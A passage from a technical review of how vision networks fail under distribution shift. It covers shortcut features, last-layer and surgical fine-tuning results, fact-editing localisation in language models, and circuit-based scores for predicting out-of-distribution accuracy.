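| DeiT-Ti | 81% | 51% | 16% |
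| ResNet-18 | 39% | 37% | 7% |
| VGG-11 | 19% | 33% | 13% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 30% | 25% | 5% |

In ten of the twelve cases, most of the encoding of spurious features happens in the second half of the network, so the abstract's claim that shallow layers predominantly encode these features fits only DeiT-Ti with a watermark and, barely, with a background. The encoding does generally happen in earlier layers than the forgetting of real features.

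Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Distribution Shift* that a shortcut does harm only if it is easier for the network than the core feature. They measured difficulty by prediction depth, the layer after which a simple classifier based on similar training examples no longer changes its answer. In one test, each picture combined clothing (the core feature) with a second image that perfectly matched the label. When the second image was a handwritten digit, which was easier than the clothing (mean prediction depth 2.2 versus 3.9), ResNet-18 scored 51% with the digit blanked out, no better than chance. When it was a plane or car, which was harder (6.8), the network did not rely on it and scored 99% on the clothing alone.

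CelebA fits this rule less obviously. Hair colour seems like a simpler feature than gender, yet the gender shortcut more than triples the error. Perhaps gender is easier for a pretrained network because lighting and backgrounds make blond hair hard to identify. Prediction depths for both features would show which is easier, but Tsoy and Konstantinov did not measure them.

*Inside-Out* explains its Dependency Depth Bias (DDB) by arguing that shallow layers pick up correlations that fail under distribution shift. The gender shortcut is also a problem for this explanation, because block 4 accounts for about 60% of the encoding of gender in all four architectures. A network could depend almost entirely on its deep layers, and so have a high DDB, while still using gender to predict blond hair.

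## The failing part depends on the kind of shift

The parallel-training experiment controls what each layer learns from the start. Another approach is to take a trained network that fails on new data (the target data), retrain one part of it on a small labelled sample of those data, and measure how much accuracy returns. These experiments suggest that no single part is always at fault. Retraining early layers tends to work best when pictures are noisy or blurred, and retraining the last layer tends to work best when the network relies on shortcuts. However, the experiments identify the part that is easiest to repair, which may not be the part that failed.

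### Retraining only the last layer

A model that classifies waterbirds by the water may never have learned features for the birds, or it may have learned good ones but have a final layer that gives the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) argued in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that the features are usually adequate and the final layer's weights cause the errors.

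They trained ResNet-50s on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on ordinary pictures and on birds against plain grey. When the background matched the bird in 95% of the training pictures, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary pictures and 93.7% on grey ones. When the background matched in every training picture, accuracy was only 38.4% on ordinary pictures but still 94% on grey ones. A network trained on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the misleading backgrounds had done little damage to the features for the birds.

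The repair that Kirichenko and colleagues propose, deep feature reweighting, has three steps:

1. Train the whole network on the skewed data as usual.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze all the others.
3. Train a new last layer on a small held-out set in which every group is equally common, so that waterbirds appear on land as often as on water.

The last step is ordinary logistic regression. Kirichenko and colleagues ran it ten times on different balanced samples and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, where the shortcut is gender. Group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs a group label for every training picture, reached 91.4% and 88.9%. But with groups in their original proportions, where the shortcut usually works, the new classifier's average accuracy was lower, falling from 98.1% to 94.2% on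 Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA.

The features are not always good enough for this repair. In one test, each picture showed a handwritten digit above a car or truck, and the digit matched the label in every training picture. The network learned too little about the vehicles for a new last layer to tell them apart reliably. The method also did little for corrupted pictures. Retraining the last layer of an ImageNet network on a mix of ordinary and texture-altered pictures raised its accuracy on corrupted pictures from 39.8% to 40.7%, while training the whole network on the same mix gave 45.7%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

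Last-layer retraining may also work more because of the new data than because of the last layer. Earlier work had reported gains even when the held-out set was as imbalanced as the training set, which was hard to explain. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that the cause was neural collapse, with the common groups dominating each class's average. However, they found no sign of collapse on four benchmarks within the usual length of training. Group balance explained the gains much better. Retraining helped a lot when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, but not when the balance was the same.

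Hill and colleagues also compared retraining the last layer with ordinary training of the whole network, using the same amount of data and the same group balance. The worst-group accuracies of the two methods had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and on a dataset of online comments. Most of the benefit seems to come from the balanced data, and retraining only the last layer is a way to use them with little compute. But Odonnat and colleagues found that a classifier on an intermediate layer can do better, especially on strongly corrupted pictures.

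### Surgical fine-tuning

If retraining the last layer barely helps with corrupted pictures, perhaps another part of the network needs retraining. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, tested this by retraining one block of consecutive layers at a time and freezing the rest. They sorted their main datasets into three kinds of shift:

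- In an input-level shift, the pictures are corrupted but show the same things.
- In a feature-level shift, the classes stay the same but contain different subtypes. For instance, the class "vegetables" may contain different vegetables in the training and target data.
- In an output-level shift, the relation between features and labels changes. Waterbirds and CelebA belong here because the target data break the shortcut. In CIFAR-Flip, an artificial case, the researchers reversed the numbering of the ten labels, so class 0 became class 9.

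The networks were ResNets with three or four blocks and a final linear layer. The target samples were small, from 400 pictures for Waterbirds to 5,000 for ImageNet-C. The table shows accuracy on the target data, in per cent:

| Dataset | Kind of shift | Best part to retrain | No retraining | Whole network | Best part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Input | First block | 52.6 | 79.9 | 82.8 |
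| ImageNet-C | Input | First block | 18.2 | 50.7 | 51.6 |
| Living-17 | Feature | Middle block | 80.7 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Entity-30 | Feature | Middle block | 58.6 | 79.3 | 81.2 |
| CIFAR-Flip | Output | Last layer | 0 | 85.9 | 93.8 |
| Waterbirds | Output | Last layer | 31.7 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | Output | Last layer | 27.8 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

The Waterbirds and CelebA figures are presumably worst-group accuracies, because a model that gets both common groups right averages at least 50% when all four groups are the same size.

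Retraining the right part alone beat retraining the whole network on every dataset, but often not by much. The largest of these gains, 7.9 points, was on CIFAR-Flip, where the result is almost guaranteed because reordering the last layer's outputs undoes the shift exactly. The gain of 0.4 points on Living-17 was within the margin of error. The gain on Living-17 was much larger with a ViT pretrained as part of CLIP, where retraining only the third of its four transformer blocks gave 86.1% and retraining everything gave 77.3%.

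Lee and colleagues also tested two natural shifts. For tissue slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17), the best part of a CLIP ViT to retrain was the embedding layer, which turns patches into vectors. For satellite images of Africa (FMoW), it was the last three attention blocks. They explain that hospitals differ mainly in lighting, which is close to an input-level shift, while regions differ in the shape and spacing of buildings, which is close to a feature-level shift. This is plausible, but someone could also describe a change of region as a change of light and vegetation, and would then have predicted that early layers matter most. The categories are much easier to apply to a dataset built to contain one kind of shift.

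### Why one part might be enough

Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which holds that data are produced in separate stages and that one stage can change while the others stay the same. For example, a dog's breed determines its shape and coat, and a camera then turns the scene into pixels. A dirty lens changes only the last stage. A classifier works backwards from pixels to label, so it should need to change only its first steps to cope with the dirty lens.

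They make this precise with a two-layer network,

$$f(x) = v^\top \phi(Bx),$$

where the matrix $B$ is the first layer, the vector $v$ is the last layer, and $\phi$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose that the network is perfect on its training data and that a corruption turns every input $x$ into $Ax$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. Changing the first layer to $BA^{-1}$ repairs the network completely, because

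$$v^\top \phi(BA^{-1}Ax) = v^\top \phi(Bx).$$

Changing only the last layer may not help at all. If all the entries of $Bx$ are positive and the corruption reverses the sign of every input, the entries all become negative. The function $\phi$ then turns them into zeros, so the last layer receives no information about the input.

For a label shift, the roles are reversed. If every correct output is multiplied by $t$, changing the last layer to $tv$ repairs the network, but changing only the first layer can fail. For example, if $t = -1$ and all the entries of $v$ are positive, the network would have to produce negative outputs, which it can't do because $\phi$ never outputs a negative number.

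This shows why retraining the wrong part can fail, but not why retraining the whole network should do worse than retraining the right part, even though retraining everything could reach the same solutions. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to forgetting, and prove that it can occur in a two-layer network without $\phi$ when target examples are scarce.

In a small invented case, a network predicts $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3)$, and the right answer is $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$. In the training data $x_3$ was always zero, so the network learned $v = 1$ and $b = (1, 1, 0)$. The target sample has two examples, one with $x_1 = 1$ and one with $x_3 = 1$, and all other inputs are zero. Retraining $b$ alone gives $b = (1, 1, 1)$, which is correct for every input. Retraining $v$ as well, in very small steps, gives $v \approx 1.19$ and $b \approx (0.84, 1, 0.84)$. This fits both examples perfectly,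 but when only $x_2 = 1$, the network now predicts 1.19 instead of the correct answer, 1, which it gave before retraining. Changing the last layer, $v$, to fit the new input caused this error, and the sample can't reveal it because $x_2$ is zero in both examples.

### Choosing layers by their gradients

Trying every block takes one training run per block. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for a criterion that needs only one run, and the best they found, Auto-RGN, uses the relative gradient norm,

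$$\mathrm{RGN} = \frac{\lVert g \rVert_2}{\lVert \theta \rVert_2}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a set of weights in one layer and $g$ is the gradient of the error on the target data with respect to those weights. A large ratio means fitting the target data requires a large change relative to the size of the weights. Auto-RGN rescales the ratios to between 0 and 1 after each pass through the data and multiplies each layer's learning rate by the result, so layers with small ratios hardly change.

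On all seven datasets, Auto-RGN did at least as well as retraining the whole network. On Waterbirds and CelebA it only tied, while retraining just the last layer did better by 1.9 and 4.0 points.

The criterion is less reliable without labels. *A Layer Selection Approach to Test Time Adaptation* (Sahoo, ElAraby and colleagues, 2024) adapted ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 to unlabelled target images as they arrived, using two common training objectives. Averaged over four datasets, including PACS and Terra Incognita, Auto-RGN beat adapting all layers in every combination of network and objective, but in three of the four it left the network less accurate than no adaptation. With ResNet-50 and one of the objectives, Auto-RGN lowered accuracy on Terra Incognita from 46.1% to 40.6%. The paper's own method updates only the layer whose proposed change best matches the direction of its recent changes.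 On average, it improved on the unadapted network by 1.2 to 1.9 points.

Beating whole-network retraining also doesn't show that a criterion found the right layers, because other sets of layers might do better. *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (2026) divides a ResNet-18 into seven groups of layers and picks the three with the largest gradients on misclassified CIFAR-10 images, then retrains each of the 35 possible sets of three for comparison. The chosen set came 11th, removing a net 7 of the network's 453 errors, while the best set removed 18 and the worst added 20. The criterion was better at identifying layers to leave alone, since the most harmful sets consisted largely of layers with small gradients. The experiment involved no distribution shift and the differences in accuracy were tiny, so it doesn't refute Auto-RGN.

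### Tests on larger models

The advantage of retraining one part already shrank in some of the original experiments with larger models. Lee and colleagues repeated the Camelyon17 and FMoW tests with the AdamW optimiser, which usually suits ViTs better than the SGD optimiser they had used before. ViT-L is the larger of the two models. The table shows accuracy on the target data, in per cent:

| Part retrained | Camelyon17, ViT-B, SGD | Camelyon17, ViT-B, AdamW | FMoW, ViT-B, SGD | FMoW, ViT-B, AdamW | FMoW, ViT-L, AdamW |
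|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.2 | 96.2 | 35.5 | 41.7 | 50.3 |
| Whole network | 92.3 | 96.4 | 38.9 | 29.2 | 52.9 |
| Embedding layer | 95.6 | 96.9 | 36.0 | 41.8 | 50.1 |
| First three blocks | 92.5 | 95.0 | 39.8 | 26.7 | 51.6 |
| Last three blocks | 87.5 | 96.6 | 44.9 | 46.1 | 52.4 |
| Last layer | 90.1 | 96.7 | 36.9 | 42.6 | 52.3 |

On Camelyon17, the advantage of retraining only the embedding layer rather than the whole network fell from 3.3 points to 0.5. On FMoW, retraining only the last three blocks of the smaller model with AdamW beat retraining the whole network by 17 points, but mainly because retraining the whole network was unstable and made it worse. In the larger model, retraining everything was best by half a point. The samples were very small, with 100 pictures for Camelyon17 and 62 for FMoW, which should have favoured retraining fewer weights.

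The most extensive recent test uses robots. Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, studied five pretrained models with 93 million to 7 billion parameters that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They fine-tuned each region of a model separately and measured how far its weights moved relative to their original size:

$$\rho(r) = \frac{\lVert \theta^{(r)*} - \theta^{(r)} \rVert_2}{\lVert \theta^{(r)} \rVert_2}.$$

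$\theta^{(r)}$ stands for the weights of region $r$ before fine-tuning and $\theta^{(r)*}$ for the weights afterwards. Changes in lighting and colour changed the vision encoder's weights most, and reworded instructions changed the language model's most. New objects changed the weights of both the vision encoder and the action head, which produces the movements. Every model showed this pattern, and on a second simulated benchmark the region that changed most was the same in all 25 combinations of model and shift. Because the regions are modules with different functions, the result is better evidence that the part to retrain depends on the kind of shift than that it depends on depth.

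A test on a physical robot arm shows how much the choice of region can matter. With reworded instructions, the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts before adaptation and in 22 after full fine-tuning. Syed and colleagues then used low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to frozen weights. The robot succeeded 21 times when they put about 3 million trainable parameters in the later layers of the language model, but only 7 times when they spread a similar number evenly over the whole model.

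Adapting only one region worked poorly when several things changed at once. In a simulation with new lighting, clutter, objects and instructions, the same model succeeded in 56.1% of attempts when all the trainable parameters were in the region that had moved most. Spreading the same number evenly across regions gave 62.4%, and dividing them according to each region's estimated need gave 73.4%, close to the 74.6% from full fine-tuning. The other four models also did worse with one region than with an even spread. This fits the causal account, which predicts that a shift affecting several stages needs repairs in several places.

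You can't always identify the region from the name of the shift, though. In simulation, clutter around the target affected the action head most. On the physical robot, the "spatial" shift partly hid the target itself, and the estimated need was spread over the middle and later layers of the vision encoder. On the robot, no method of choosing regions was clearly better than the others.

Some newer papers have "surgical fine-tuning" in the title but don't test the original claim. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) applies the term to frontier language models but uses ordinary low-rank fine-tuning on demonstrations, without locating particular weights. As of late 2026, evidence from ResNets, ViTs and large robot models supports the link between the kind of shift and the best part to retrain. Retraining only that part is sound advice mainly when the shift changes one thing and target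 data are scarce.

### The repaired part and the faulty part

Can the best part to retrain reveal where a failure began? Lee and colleagues ran an experiment in which they knew the answer. They damaged one part of a CIFAR-10 network by adding noise to its weights, then retrained each part in turn. These are the resulting accuracies, in per cent:

| Part retrained | Noise in block 1 | Noise in block 2 | Noise in block 3 | Noise in last layer |
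|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5 | 27.7 | 27.2 | 37.4 |
| Block 2 | 68.8 | 92.6 | 46.6 | 61.0 |
| Block 3 | 48.0 | 59.7 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Last layer | 33.7 | 34.8 | 62.0 | 91.8 |
| Whole network | 87.8 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 91.3 |

Retraining the damaged part always restored accuracy to about 92%. When any of the three blocks was damaged, retraining any other single part left accuracy well below that. But when the last layer was damaged, retraining block 3 worked as well as retraining the last layer itself, so no one could tell from the repaired networks alone which of the two had been faulty.

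In that case an earlier part made up for a later fault, but a later part can also make up for an earlier fault if enough information gets through. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's small ViT, for example, early blocks did most of the encoding of the watermark, yet a clean last layer prevented most of the damage. So the success of last-layer retraining on Waterbirds doesn't rule out a shortcut that entered the network much earlier. Syed and colleagues similarly warn that, in their own measure, a large region may move a lot because it is compensating for errors that arise elsewhere.

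Even corrupted pictures may not require changes to the early layers. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a whole ViT-Base on blurred ImageNet pictures, which raised its accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. They then applied the final classifier to the output of every layer. Only from the middle to late layers did the fine-tuned model give the right class a higher probability than the original model did. This is weak evidence of where the repair happened, because every layer had changed and the final classifier may not decode early layers' outputs correctly. Fine-tuning on blur barely changed accuracy on noisy pictures, and vice versa, so a repair for one input-level shift may not work for another.

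A repair need not change any of the original weights. *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) examines networks that approximate physical simulations. On new geometries, full fine-tuning gave an error of 0.0387. Freezing every pretrained weight and training an added module with 5% as many parameters gave 0.0412.

The best part to retrain can also depend on how the retraining works. Sahoo and colleagues found that switching training objectives sometimes changed which block was best to retrain, even with the same network and target pictures. The switch can't have changed where the failure originated, because the network was already failing before they chose an objective.

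### Small samples and frozen layers

Part of the advantage of surgical fine-tuning comes from changing fewer weights. On CIFAR-10-C, the gap between retraining the first block and retraining the whole network narrowed as Lee and colleagues added target images. They expect retraining more layers to work better when target data is plentiful.

Their experiments with unlabelled pictures separate this effect from the choice of layer. They used MEMO, a method that makes small changes to a network so that it gives confident and consistent answers for altered copies of one picture. In one setting, they restored the original weights after each picture. In the other, they kept the changes, so that mistakes could accumulate. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, in per cent, where the unadapted network scored 67.8%:

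| Part adapted | Weights restored after each picture | Changes kept |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| First layer | 69.0 | 75.4 |
| Last layer | 67.9 | 67.8 |

When the weights were restored each time, adapting the whole network worked best. Adapting only the first layer was better only when changes accumulated. On ImageNet-C, accumulated changes to the whole network cut accuracy from 46.5% to 1.8%, while adapting only the first transformer block raised it to 49.0%. Freezing most of the network evidently protects it from bad updates, but the first layer must also be a useful place to make changes, because adapting only the last layer leaves even more of the network frozen and had almost no effect in either setting.

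### Finding and editing facts in language models

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared location and repair more directly in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that the language model GPT-J could complete, such as which country Paris is in. They located each fact with causal tracing, which scrambles the subject of the sentence, restores the model's original activations in a few layers at a time, and records how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then edited one layer's weights to make the model give a false answer.

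Some layers were good places to edit, whichever fact was involved. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked. The tracing effect explained only 1.6%, although edits should work best in the layers where it is largest if facts are easiest to change where the model stores them.

Editing can succeed even at components chosen at random. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) looked for the attention heads that make a language model answer truthfully. They used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 heads. Optimised changes to those heads worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model for truthfulness, but so did optimised changes to 16 random heads. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own.

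Better agreement about where facts are located doesn't settle where to edit them either. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which compared three methods of locating facts in a model called Dream, causal tracing had a rank correlation of 0.98 with each of the other two. The correlation between the location of the facts and the layers where edits worked best was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in later layers where tracing had found much less.

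## How one model's circuit changes when its inputs shift

A deployed network's circuit can change when its input data changes, even though the network's weights stay fixed. An edge's weight in the circuit is an average over the pictures that the network processes, so an edge that carries coat texture to the classifier may matter a lot for photographs and hardly at all for line drawings.

*Inside-Out* reports that models that depend more on deep layers tend to generalise better. This comparison between models doesn't show that a single model depends less on its deep layers as its inputs become less familiar and its accuracy falls. A weak ViT might rely on its early layers for both photographs and sketches. Its Dependency Depth Bias (DDB) would then be equally low on both, so it wouldn't show that the model was failing on the sketches.

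### Contradictory patterns at the level of layers

The second half of *Inside-Out* follows one ViT per dataset across several shifted domains. Peng and colleagues extracted the ViT's circuit on each domain, summed the edge weights by layer, and looked for sums that correlated with high accuracy. They had found a consistent pattern when comparing models, but here layer-to-layer connections that correlated with high accuracy on one dataset correlated with low accuracy on another. The layer totals stayed fairly stable under shift, while the weights of individual edges changed more as the shift grew.

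This is weaker evidence against a depth effect than it may seem. With 78 layer-to-layer sums and only 9 to 34 shifted domains per dataset, a weighted combination of the sums can fit the accuracies almost perfectly by chance, so the fitted patterns could easily contradict each other even if a modest depth effect existed. According to its supplement, *Inside-Out* also picked its ViTs by their DDB, except on ImageNet, where it used an off-the-shelf model. This choice matters because a network that already depends heavily on its deep layers may change differently from one that doesn't.

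### The Circuit Shift Score

Since the layer totals were no help, Peng and colleagues compared individual edges. Their Circuit Shift Score (CSS) is the distance between a model's circuit on familiar data and its circuit on new data:

$$\mathrm{CSS} = d\big(R(c_{\text{ID}}),\, R(c_{\text{OOD}})\big).$$

Here $c$ is the set of edge weights, $R$ is a way of representing it, and $d$ is a distance. The calculation needs no labels.

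*Inside-Out* tries six distances. Three of them treat the circuit as a long list of edge weights:

- The Euclidean distance measures the overall change in the weights.
- The cosine distance ignores a change that scales every weight by the same factor.
- The rank distance uses only the order of the edges from most to least important. It equals $1 - \rho$, where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation between the two lists.

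The other three treat the circuit as a graph. The Jaccard distance takes the strongest edges in each circuit and measures what share of them appear in only one of the two. The remaining two compare spectra, which are sets of numbers that summarise a graph's overall shape. One compares the eigenvalues of the graphs' Laplacian matrices directly, and the other (NetLSD) compares how heat would spread through the graphs.

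A made-up circuit with five edges shows how the list-based distances differ. Shift A makes some edges swap positions, while shift B halves every weight.

| | Familiar data | Shift A | Shift B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep edge 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Deep edge 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Deep edge 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Shallow edge 1 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
| Shallow edge 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
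| Deep total ÷ shallow total | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rank distance | | 0.50 | 0 |
| Cosine distance | | 0.31 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance | | 0.45 | 0.29 |

On familiar data, the edges rank 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5 in the order of the table. Under shift A they rank 2, 1, 4, 5 and 3. The differences are 1, 1, 0, 2 and 2, and their squares add up to 10, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10}{5 \times 24} = 0.5,$$

and the rank distance is 0.5. The ratio of deep to shallow dependence is 4 in all three columns, so DDB doesn't change at all. This is how a circuit can be rewired while its layer totals stay the same.

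In the experiments, the list-based distances did much better than the graph-based ones, and the rank distance worked best. This is a little surprising, because ranking weights every edge equally. If most of a ViT's edges have very little effect on the output, the score will mostly reflect changes in the order of these weak edges.

### Four monitored models

*Inside-Out* tests CSS on four datasets:

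- **PACS:** The model learned from sketches. Peng and colleagues split each of the other three styles at random into three parts, which gives nine shifted domains.
- **Camelyon17:** The model learned from eight tissue slides from each of two hospitals. The other 34 slides serve as one domain each, with four from the same two hospitals and 30 from three new ones.
- **FMoW:** The model learned to classify land use from satellite images. The shifted domains combine two later periods with five world regions, which gives ten.
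- **ImageNet:** The 27 shifted domains are a set of sketches, a newly collected test set, and five corruptions at five strengths.

The table uses results from *Inside-Out* to compare the rank version of CSS with the best output-based measure on each dataset. Each cell lists R², the rank correlation with accuracy, and the share of domain pairs in the right order (calculated from Kendall's correlation, which counts such pairs). ATC is average thresholded confidence, and MDE is an "energy" computed from the network's raw class scores.

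| Dataset | CSS | Best output-based measure |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.91 / 0.98 / 97% | ATC: 0.65 / 0.62 / 72% |
| FMoW | 0.72 / 0.75 / 86% | MDE: 0.43 / 0.72 / 81% |
| Camelyon17 | 0.52 / 0.81 / 80% | MDE: 0.04 / 0.27 / 59% |
| ImageNet | 0.95 / 0.96 / 93% | ATC: 0.94 / 0.96 / 93% |

Camelyon17 provides the best evidence for CSS. ATC ranked different models on this dataset nearly as well as DDB did, but no confidence-based measure is much use when the model stays the same and the slides change. CSS still puts four out of five pairs of slides in the right order.

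The other results are less impressive than they look. On ImageNet, CSS has no advantage over ATC, which takes a small fraction of the compute. The PACS figure covers only three styles. If the model's accuracy differs clearly between them, a measure that ordered the styles correctly and guessed the order within each would average a rank correlation of 0.90. On FMoW, the published correlations can't come from ten domains without ties, but they fit nine exactly. Nine domains give 36 pairs, of which CSS orders 31 correctly and MDE 29.

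*Inside-Out* reports an average improvement of 34.1% in its abstract, which is the difference between composite scores of 0.811 for CSS and 0.470 for ATC, the best baseline on average. Against the best baseline on each dataset, the difference falls to about 25 points, which is still large and comes mostly from PACS and Camelyon17.

### Setting an alarm

A hospital can't act on a rank correlation. It needs to know when accuracy has fallen too low, so Peng and colleagues turned CSS into an alarm:

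1. Choose the lowest acceptable accuracy, for instance 85%.
2. Create corrupted image sets with known labels, and measure the model's accuracy and CSS on each.
3. Find the corrupted set whose accuracy is closest to 85%, and use its CSS as the threshold.
4. Raise an alarm if the CSS of new, unlabelled pictures exceeds that threshold.

According to the supplement, nine of the 39 corrupted sets use stylisations such as cartoon, contour and embossing effects, and the other 30 use six corruptions (fog, frost, snow, blur and two kinds of noise), each at five strengths. When the acceptable accuracy was set between 0.8 and 0.9, the range that *Inside-Out* treats as clinically relevant, the alarm's F1 score was about 45% better than that of the best baseline. F1 combines the share of real failures that the alarm detects with the share of alarms that are justified.

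Using the alarm requires assuming that a given CSS corresponds to the same loss of accuracy under real and artificial shifts, which is not guaranteed. Fog and embossing may change a tissue classifier's circuit quite differently from another hospital's staining, and the threshold comes from a single corrupted set. On Camelyon17, a linear fit to CSS leaves almost half of the variation in accuracy unexplained. Someone with a few dozen labelled slides from a new hospital could check the threshold there before relying on it.

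Nearly all the computing time goes to extracting the circuits, since *Inside-Out* reports that comparing two circuits takes only about 52 milliseconds. A hospital could keep that time manageable by extracting a circuit from a sample of each week's slides instead of from all of them.

### Where the edges change

*Inside-Out* reports that, of the two natural shifts, the one in FMoW changed the networks' circuits across all layers, while the one in Camelyon17 changed them mostly in deep layers.

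The repair experiments suggest that failures do not always begin where the edges change most. For slides from a new hospital, Lee and colleagues had the most success retraining the embedding layer, which they attributed to differences in lighting. If they were right, the disturbance enters at the input, although the edges change mostly near the output.

Both findings can be true because an edge's weight reflects its effect on the final answer, which depends on everything that happens before and after that edge. Suppose a new stain makes the first layer's signals slightly too strong. The early edges could keep the same weights while the deep layers, which now receive unfamiliar signals, rely on different heads. The shallow layers would then be the best place for a repair even though the deep layers changed more.

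Widespread rewiring doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of accuracy, either. Pretrained ViTs lose 4 to 6 points on FMoW's shifted domains in the supplement's averages, less than models from many of the same starting points lose on Camelyon17. These averages cover many models, so they are weak evidence about the single ViT that the team monitored, and a small average loss can include a large loss in one region. But they give no reason to think that a change across all layers is worse than a change in the deep ones.

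### Comparing circuits class by class

Banerjee and colleagues also measure how circuits change between domains, but use the change to rank models. They extract a separate circuit for each class. If a network recognises dogs the same way in photographs and cartoons, the two dog circuits should be similar, and both should differ from the horse circuits.

Their method has four steps:

1. Freeze a network pretrained on ImageNet, insert small trainable modules called adapters at three or so places, and train only the adapters and a new classifier.
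2. For each class, set one adapter neuron or attention head to zero at a time, and record how much the score for that class changes. Keep the units with the largest effects (30 per layer on PACS).
3. Set each of these units to zero again and record how much the selected units in the next adapted layer respond. A large enough response becomes an edge.
4. Compare the circuits from two domains by counting the small tree-shaped patterns that they share, which gives a similarity between 0 and 1.

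The Circuit Alignment Score (CAS) is the average similarity between circuits for the same class minus the average similarity between circuits for different classes. With $S_{ij}$ for the similarity between class $i$'s circuit in one domain and class $j$'s circuit in the other,

$$\mathrm{CAS} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i = j} S_{ij} \; - \; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j} S_{ij}.$$

Suppose the photograph and cartoon circuits have a similarity of 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for horses, while the similarities between dog and horse circuits are 0.3 and 0.4. The score is the average same-class similarity minus the average cross-class similarity, which is 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35. It falls if the dog circuit changes between domains, which Banerjee and colleagues call drift, or if the dog and horse circuits become more alike, which they call entanglement.

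CAS falls as the shift grows. Averaged over 48 models, it was 0.62 between art paintings and photographs, 0.45 between art paintings and sketches, and 0.28 between photographs and sketches. In another test, Banerjee and colleagues used an image generator to turn art paintings gradually into photographs while keeping the subject and its pose. CAS fell steadily in all four architectures as the paintings became more like photographs.

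Some of the difference between two circuits is noise from the extraction. When Banerjee and colleagues extracted circuits repeatedly from different samples of the same PACS domain, the average dissimilarity was 0.10, compared with 0.50 between domains. The extraction method can also affect how much change appears. *Certified Circuits* (2026) extracted class circuits on ImageNet and again on shifted versions of it, using a method that leaves out components it can't select reliably. The two circuits generally shared more components than they did with ordinary extraction. On one test set, ImageNet-O, the overlap varied widely from class to class with both methods. These comparisons don't establish whether a changed circuit means that the network computes its answer differently.

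### How well the alignment score ranks models

Banerjee and colleagues rank models by averaging CAS over all pairs of training domains, so they need no images from the target domain. The method requires models trained on several domains, so it doesn't suit a network trained only on photographs. With a single training domain, the rank correlation between CAS and OOD accuracy was between 0.39 and 0.52.

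On PACS, the rank correlation over 48 models was 0.88 for CAS and 0.73 for ID accuracy. The CAS correlation ranged from 0.83 with sketches as the target to 0.93 with cartoons. On the cartoon task, testing models in order of CAS would find the best one within 5 attempts, compared with 7 for ID accuracy and 18 for ATC. The CAS correlation was 0.82 on Office-Home and 0.79 on DomainNet, although the six results behind the DomainNet figure average 0.76.

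This advantage depends on two choices. One is the method of comparing circuits:

| Measure | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, shared tree patterns | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| CAS, optimal transport | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| CAS, shared random walks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| ID accuracy | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

With random walks, CAS is hardly better than ID accuracy. The other choice is the number of units to keep in each layer. Banerjee and colleagues used 30 for PACS, 60 for Office-Home and 164 for DomainNet, the values that gave the highest correlation on each dataset. On DomainNet, the correlation was 0.65 with 20 units and 0.70 with 40. A developer with no labelled target data couldn't tune the number this way, and would probably do somewhat worse than the headline figures.

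Much of the variation in accuracy also comes from the training objective. Models with ordinary training had low CAS and low accuracy, while models trained with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which pushes a network towards features that work equally well in every training domain, had high CAS and high accuracy. A measure that only separated these groups would therefore correlate fairly well with accuracy. But CAS also ranked the models within each objective, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96, so the differences between groups can't explain the whole result.

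### What the ranking guarantee assumes

The abstract of *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* describes a proof that CAS recovers the true ranking of models by OOD accuracy. What Banerjee and colleagues prove without further assumptions is narrower. Let $m$ be the difference between two models' average CAS over all possible domains, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of that difference from domain to domain. If we estimate the averages from $M$ randomly drawn domains, the probability of putting the two models in the wrong order is at most

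$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M m^2}.$$

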